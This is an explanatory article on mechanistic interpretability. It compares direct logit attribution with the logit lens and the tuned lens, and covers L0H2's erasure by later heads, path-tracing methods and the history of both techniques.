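Across 300 random samples of training text, the output of head L0H2 (layer 0, head 2, counting from zero) stayed in the residual stream through layer 1, with a ratio near 1. The ratio dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. To check that this removal depended on L0H2, the researchers subtracted its output from what the layer-2 heads read through their value matrices. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on value composition.

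The erasure also appeared in the logit contributions. Janiak and colleagues took 30 samples of training text and applied DLA to the difference between the model's top two predictions at every position. L0H2's contribution had a correlation of only −0.159 with the combined contribution of the six cleaning heads, possibly because those heads also have other functions. For the part of their output that came from reading L0H2, the correlation was −0.716. In a later version of the study, this second correlation was −0.702, and the cleaning heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution on average.

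They then looked for predictions where DLA would give L0H2 undeserved credit. They picked four tokens whose unembedding rows lined up with its usual output and wrote a prompt for each:

| Prompt | Top two predictions | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom", "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State", "University" | 1.89 |
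| The start of a Python class, ending in `def` | `__`, `get` | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church", "church" | 0.94 |

DLA gave L0H2 a significant contribution on all four prompts. Janiak and colleagues then replaced the head's input with unrelated text, 300 times per prompt. Its contribution barely changed, while those of other heads with high DLA changed greatly. L0H2 therefore favored "bottom" over "top" regardless of the text, and not because the prompt mentioned a cupboard with a top.

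The replacement test alone would not prove that the head has no effect, because a constant push towards a token can still change a prediction. The erasure shows that most of this push never reaches the logits. Together, the experiments show that DLA does not measure a component's total causal influence. The decomposition of the logits into a sum still holds, because it includes the cleaning heads' negative contributions. The evidence comes from one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking DLA on varied prompts and combining it with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another to measure its effect.

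### Direct contributions compared with interventions

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), which translates transformers into readable programs, finds similar gaps in other models. It warns that unembedding a component's output can give an "illusory" interpretation if the component acts mainly through later ones. If an MLP's output reaches the logits through a later head, the output should be multiplied by that head's OV matrix before the unembedding. Many components, such as the previous-token head, also matter mainly because they determine where later heads attend.

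*Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (2026) compares direct contributions with the effect of removing a small core of neurons and letting later blocks respond. In 8 of 24 combinations of training run and block, the two estimates had opposite signs.

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, removed the highest-contributing neurons and attention channels from a model with the architecture of GPT-2 Small. The target logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the sum of their contributions. Oskin attributes the shortfall to the remaining components, which compute something different after the removal, but the change in the final normalization may explain some of it. Oskin also found that DLA was skewed toward late layers. The direct contribution of the later half of the model was about twice that of the earlier half, but removing the later half's top 16 components changed 32% of predictions,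 compared with 29% for the earlier half.

DLA can still find heads that matter as a group. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) looked for heads that answer questions from the meaning of a passage instead of copying its words. They scored each head by its direct contribution from the relevant passage, compared with the rest of the text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best earlier method, which is based on attention, reduced it to 0.292.

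The ranking of individual heads was less reliable. Gema and colleagues compared it with a ranking from activation patching, and the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Several layer-0 heads in Gemma scored highly on direct contribution but not on patching. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other heads may compensate when a researcher changes just one of them. The researchers could not distinguish between these explanations with this experiment.

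### Following composed paths through larger models

Several methods are designed to recover the paths that DLA merges. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) isolates the direct link between two parts of a network by calculating the gradient of one with respect to the other while blocking every route through a third part. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) takes the difference between a model's outputs on a given input and a baseline input, and divides it among paths through combinations of heads. In a vision transformer with an average image as the baseline, the path contributions added up to within 0.2% of the total difference for one class of object. Paths through heads in a middle block carried a large share of the output, while most of the output bypassed the heads in blocks 1 and 10.

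MLP layers remain the main difficulty, and the methods handle them differently. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces each one with a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer using a small number of active features. Freezing the attention patterns, normalization scales and the features' nonlinearities makes the replacement model linear around the prompt, so researchers can graph the contributions from input tokens to logits. How well this graph describes the original model depends on how well the transcoders imitate its MLP layers.

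*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original MLPs. It carries each component's output forward through the later layers with attention patterns and neuron activations fixed, and the final contributions still add up to the logit. In the erasure example, it would credit the first head with 0.5, because the erasure would count against the head whose output caused it. The method divides each neuron's activation among its sources with a softmax, a choice that the model does not determine. For the neuron that received 3 and −2, this rule would assign about 99% of the activation to the first head and a small positive share to the second, even though the second head's contribution was negative. Because attention patterns are fixed, the previous-token head also gets no credit for key composition.

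Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) follow that route in *Every Component Is a Lookup*. They start with DLA and pass each component's credit backward to whatever supplied its inputs, splitting a head's credit equally among its keys, queries and values. On 100 prompts where GPT-2 Small must choose between two names, they checked three connections that Wang and colleagues had established by intervention. The expected type of head appeared on the correct branch in at least 95% of cases, and its median rank was third or better among heads above layer 0.

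Layer-0 components also received high credit, but on every prompt. When Chen and colleagues changed the prompts so that no name was repeated, the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the layer-0 components appeared about as often as before. Backward tracing alone could not separate the two groups, so a comparison with matched prompts that lacked the task was needed.

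## How the logit lens and direct logit attribution are related

DLA applies the unembedding to the output of one component, while the logit lens applies it to the whole residual stream partway through a model. The blogger nostalgebraist named the logit lens and described it in *interpreting GPT* (2020), the year before Elhage and colleagues published their framework. Both methods turn internal vectors into scores for vocabulary tokens, and later papers often treat them as versions of one technique.

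### What nostalgebraist found in GPT-2

The post studies the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers (here meaning whole blocks), a residual stream 1,600 wide and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 embeds tokens with a matrix and uses the transpose of that matrix, the unembedding, to turn the final vector into logits. nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the intermediate vectors as well. The procedure normalizes the residual stream after any block, multiplies it by the unembedding and applies softmax, which gives a next-token probability distribution for every layer.

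The test text came from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Some very early layers gave nonsense. Later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and then better predictions, although not every token went through all of these phases. After "an aut", an early prediction of "oreceptor" gave way to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the model first predicted "million" and later a comma, but the correct token was "billion". In most cases, the final prediction already ranked highly by the middle layers.

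nostalgebraist had expected the early layers to resemble the input token and the late ones the output, with a gradual switch in between. But after the first block, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final output than like the input. Two commenters pointed out that the plots exaggerated this jump, because they measured every layer's divergence from the output. Measured from the input, the jump was still there but far smaller. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high among 50,000.

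The direct path from the 2021 framework may explain part of the jump. In GPT-2, $W_U$ is the transpose of $W_E$, so (ignoring normalization) the direct path is $W_U W_E = W_E^\top W_E$. This matrix is symmetric, so it gives "Obama" after "Barack" the same score as "Barack" after "Obama". It also gives the current token a very high score, although text seldom repeats a token immediately. Other components have to correct both faults, and the lens readings suggest that the first block makes much of the correction.

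Another prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked first only in the last few layers, which surprised nostalgebraist because the full phrase had already appeared in the prompt. An induction head late in the network would produce this pattern. The lens decodes one position at a time, so it can't show a copied word until a head has moved it to that position. At the position of the first "plasma", the layers preserved the token strikingly well. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers keep rare tokens available for copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the GPT-3 abstract did not fit this explanation.

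The logit lens would give meaningless token scores at intermediate layers if the network rotated its vectors at every layer, which it could do without losing information. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the vector as it is, which tends to keep all layers in the same basis. Weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the weights, favors many small changes over one large one. For example, ten steps of 0.1 add $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ to the penalty, while one step of 1 adds 1. nostalgebraist also warned that the activations probably contain other information that token scores do not reveal, and used the word "lens" to signal this.

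### A running total and its terms

In the notation used for DLA, the lens at layer $k$ gives

$$\text{Lens}^k = \frac{1}{\sigma(x^k)}\,\widetilde{W}_U\, x^k + b.$$

Since $x^k$ is the sum of everything written so far, the lens decodes a running total and DLA decodes one of its terms. The two differ in their divisor, however. The lens divides by the size of the stream at layer $k$, and DLA divides by its size at the end. For any token $t$,

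$$\text{Lens}^k_t - b_t = \frac{\sigma(x^N)}{\sigma(x^k)} \sum_{c \,\text{ up to }\, k} \text{DLA}_t(c).$$

The lens therefore equals the sum of the direct contributions so far only if it uses the frozen final scale. The vectors from the Paris and Rome example give these values for Paris minus Rome:

| After | Running total | Lens, own scale | Lens, final scale | DLA of the newest part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
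| Embedding | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Head | (3, 0) | 2.83 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| MLP | (3.5, 1) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0 |

With the final scale, each step in the lens column exactly equals that component's DLA. With the ordinary lens, the preference for Paris falls by 0.50 at the MLP, only because the MLP increased the norm of the residual stream. A researcher who attributes the change between two ordinary lens readings to the layer between them will therefore include the effect of this rescaling in the layer's contribution.

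The choice of divisor matters less for the order of the tokens. Apart from the constants $b_t$, changing the divisor at any one layer multiplies all the scores by the same positive number, so the top guess stays the same and only the confidence changes. After the head, the odds for Paris are about 17 to 1 with the stream's own scale and 10 to 1 with the final one.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the lens as an aggregate view and DLA as one layer's share, but its formula for DLA normalizes the layer's output by that output's own size. In the example, this would give 1 for the embedding, 3.16 for the head and 0 for the MLP, for a total of 4.16, but the model's actual logit difference is 2.33.

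### Stopping early and assigning credit

A lens reading at a given layer is what the model would predict if it stopped there. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* describes the lens as equivalent to setting the outputs of all later layers to zero. When only one component is left to remove, removing it changes the reading by that component's direct effect. This is why the drop of 0.50 above matches the MLP's direct effect in the earlier comparison.

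DLA measures how much each part of the model contributed directly to the score in a complete run. nostalgebraist noted in 2020 that the logit lens leaves this out, since it shows what GPT "believes" after each step "rather than how it updates that belief inside the step". If one head adds 4 to a logit difference and another head in the same layer subtracts 4, the two cancel and the lens shows no change from them, while DLA lists both contributions.

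The methods also diverge once a model becomes confident, because the lens usually reports probabilities. The glossary gives an example with 100 components that each add 1 to the correct token's logit while all other logits stay at 0. Removing any one of them barely changes the log probability, although together they determine the answer. Similarly, with a fixed scale and 50,000 other tokens, the lens would show the probability reaching 99.99% after the first 20 components, and the other 80 would seem to do nothing. DLA attributes 1 logit to each of the 100 components.

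In their related work section, Elhage and colleagues wrote that the lens explores the same linear structure they relied on, and that their own approach could be seen as a similar observation. They differed in deciding that the residual stream "isn't actually the fundamental object to study". Because the stream is a sum of the outputs of many heads and neurons, they found it more natural to multiply out the weights and see how each part connects to the logits. They then pushed the linear expansion as far back into the model as they could. On this account, DLA is the first step beyond the lens, and path expansion continues from there.

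### The tuned lens

The lens worked less well on other models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family and tried a variant that also runs the model's last block before decoding. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported that the variant helped only partly. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, in more than half of the layers, its top prediction was often the input token, which is closer to what nostalgebraist had expected of GPT-2.

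Belrose and colleagues also found that the lens was biased, meaning that it gave some tokens systematically more probability than the final layer did. They measured this by comparing each token's average probability over a large body of text. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens and the final output differed by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits, although one model is about 75 times larger than the other. They concluded that lens readings cannot be a record of beliefs changing in response to evidence, because a rational agent's beliefs should not move in a direction that an observer can predict.

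They proposed two causes. The first is that later layers may have outputs whose average is far from zero, so deleting those layers also deletes a constant that the model relies on. The second is representational drift, in which the same information may take a different form at different depths. In Pythia 12B, layers that were further apart had less similar patterns of variation in the residual stream, and one early layer introduced two outlier dimensions that dominated the rest.

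The tuned lens corrects for both causes with a learned matrix $A_k$ and a learned vector $d_k$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}^k = \text{Lens}\left(A_k x^k + d_k\right).$$

Belrose and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained $A_k$ and $d_k$ to match the final layer's probabilities. The resulting predictions were better than the ordinary lens's on every model family they tested, with up to 20 billion parameters, and much less biased. A correction trained for one layer usually worked nearly as well on neighboring layers, and it worked worse where the two layers' patterns of variation differed more (a correlation of −0.78). This supports the idea of gradual drift. Directions that strongly influenced the tuned lens also tended to disproportionately influence the model's own output.

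This improvement makes the tuned lens less suited to attribution. Because $A_k$ is trained to predict the final output, it can do some of the computation that later layers normally do. One could still split the tuned lens into a term $W_U A_k c$ for each component output $c$, but these terms would add up to the tuned lens's estimate rather than the model's logit.

### Does the objection apply to DLA?

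The logit lens's failures on BLOOM and GPT-Neo do not affect the sum that DLA is based on. The lens leaves out what later layers write, while DLA includes their outputs as separate terms. An early component's output is still present in the final residual stream, and the unembedding is applied to it there, regardless of what the lens shows at the middle layers.

Both proposed causes affect what an early component's DLA value means. Suppose an early layer adds 3 to the logit of "the" on every prompt and a later layer always subtracts 3. DLA assigns +3 to the early layer and −3 to the later one every time, so neither value gives any information about the prompt. The erasure that Janiak and colleagues found is a similar case, in which the later heads respond to what the early head wrote.

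Drift raises a different problem, because a component may write information in a form that only later layers can use. Elhage and colleagues found that in large models the unembedding is concentrated in a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. Both methods almost entirely miss anything a component writes outside those dimensions, even if later layers depend on it heavily.

*InversionView* (2024) gives an example from the task in which GPT-2 Small chooses between two names. Some heads write a signal that keeps later heads from attending to the repeated name. The later heads read this signal through their query matrices, so it need not look like any relevant token when unembedded. The paper recommends following Wang and colleagues, who found the heads that affect the logits directly, applied DLA to those, and studied the others with different experiments. Consistent with this advice,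 it found that DLA often revealed the information carried by upper-layer heads in factual recall. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* criticizes many studies for skipping this check and justifying their readings only by how plausible the resulting tokens look.

### The name and the credit

The 2021 framework paper used the formula under the name "logit effect". The current name was in use by March 2022, when *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) discussed the "direct logit attributions" of a head in layer 7 of a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, this head attended to the word in an earlier language that matched the one coming next. Taken together, the head's direct contributions favored the correct translation, but it did not always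 raise that translation's logit directly. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to process the head's output further. Direct logit attribution does not measure such indirect effects, a limitation that later critics also described.

In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum applied the method to public models and reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, mostly from the middle layers onward. Lieberum's test required a head to attend to the right earlier token and raise that token's logit. An accompanying interactive page showed attention and logit attribution for every head.

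Later papers disagree about where DLA came from. Chughtai and colleagues and *InversionView* both describe it as an extension of the logit lens. Chughtai and colleagues cite nostalgebraist for the lens and Elhage and colleagues for the sum over components. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* instead credits both the framework paper and Wang and colleagues. Ferrando and colleagues don't credit anyone for the basic formula, but they credit the split by neuron to Geva and colleagues (2022) and the split by source position to their own 2023 work. The glossary lists the two methods separately and describes them as similar.

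Mathematically, it is fair to call DLA an extension of the logit lens, since the lens at a fixed scale is a cumulative sum of DLA. It is less certain that DLA grew out of the lens historically. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance but presented their approach as a different choice of what to study, and the split into single heads and neurons came from their framework. However, nostalgebraist had also started to look inside the blocks seven months before the framework paper appeared. An edit to the original logit lens post, dated 17 May 2021, links to a new notebook that explores the contributions of the attention and MLP sub-blocks.
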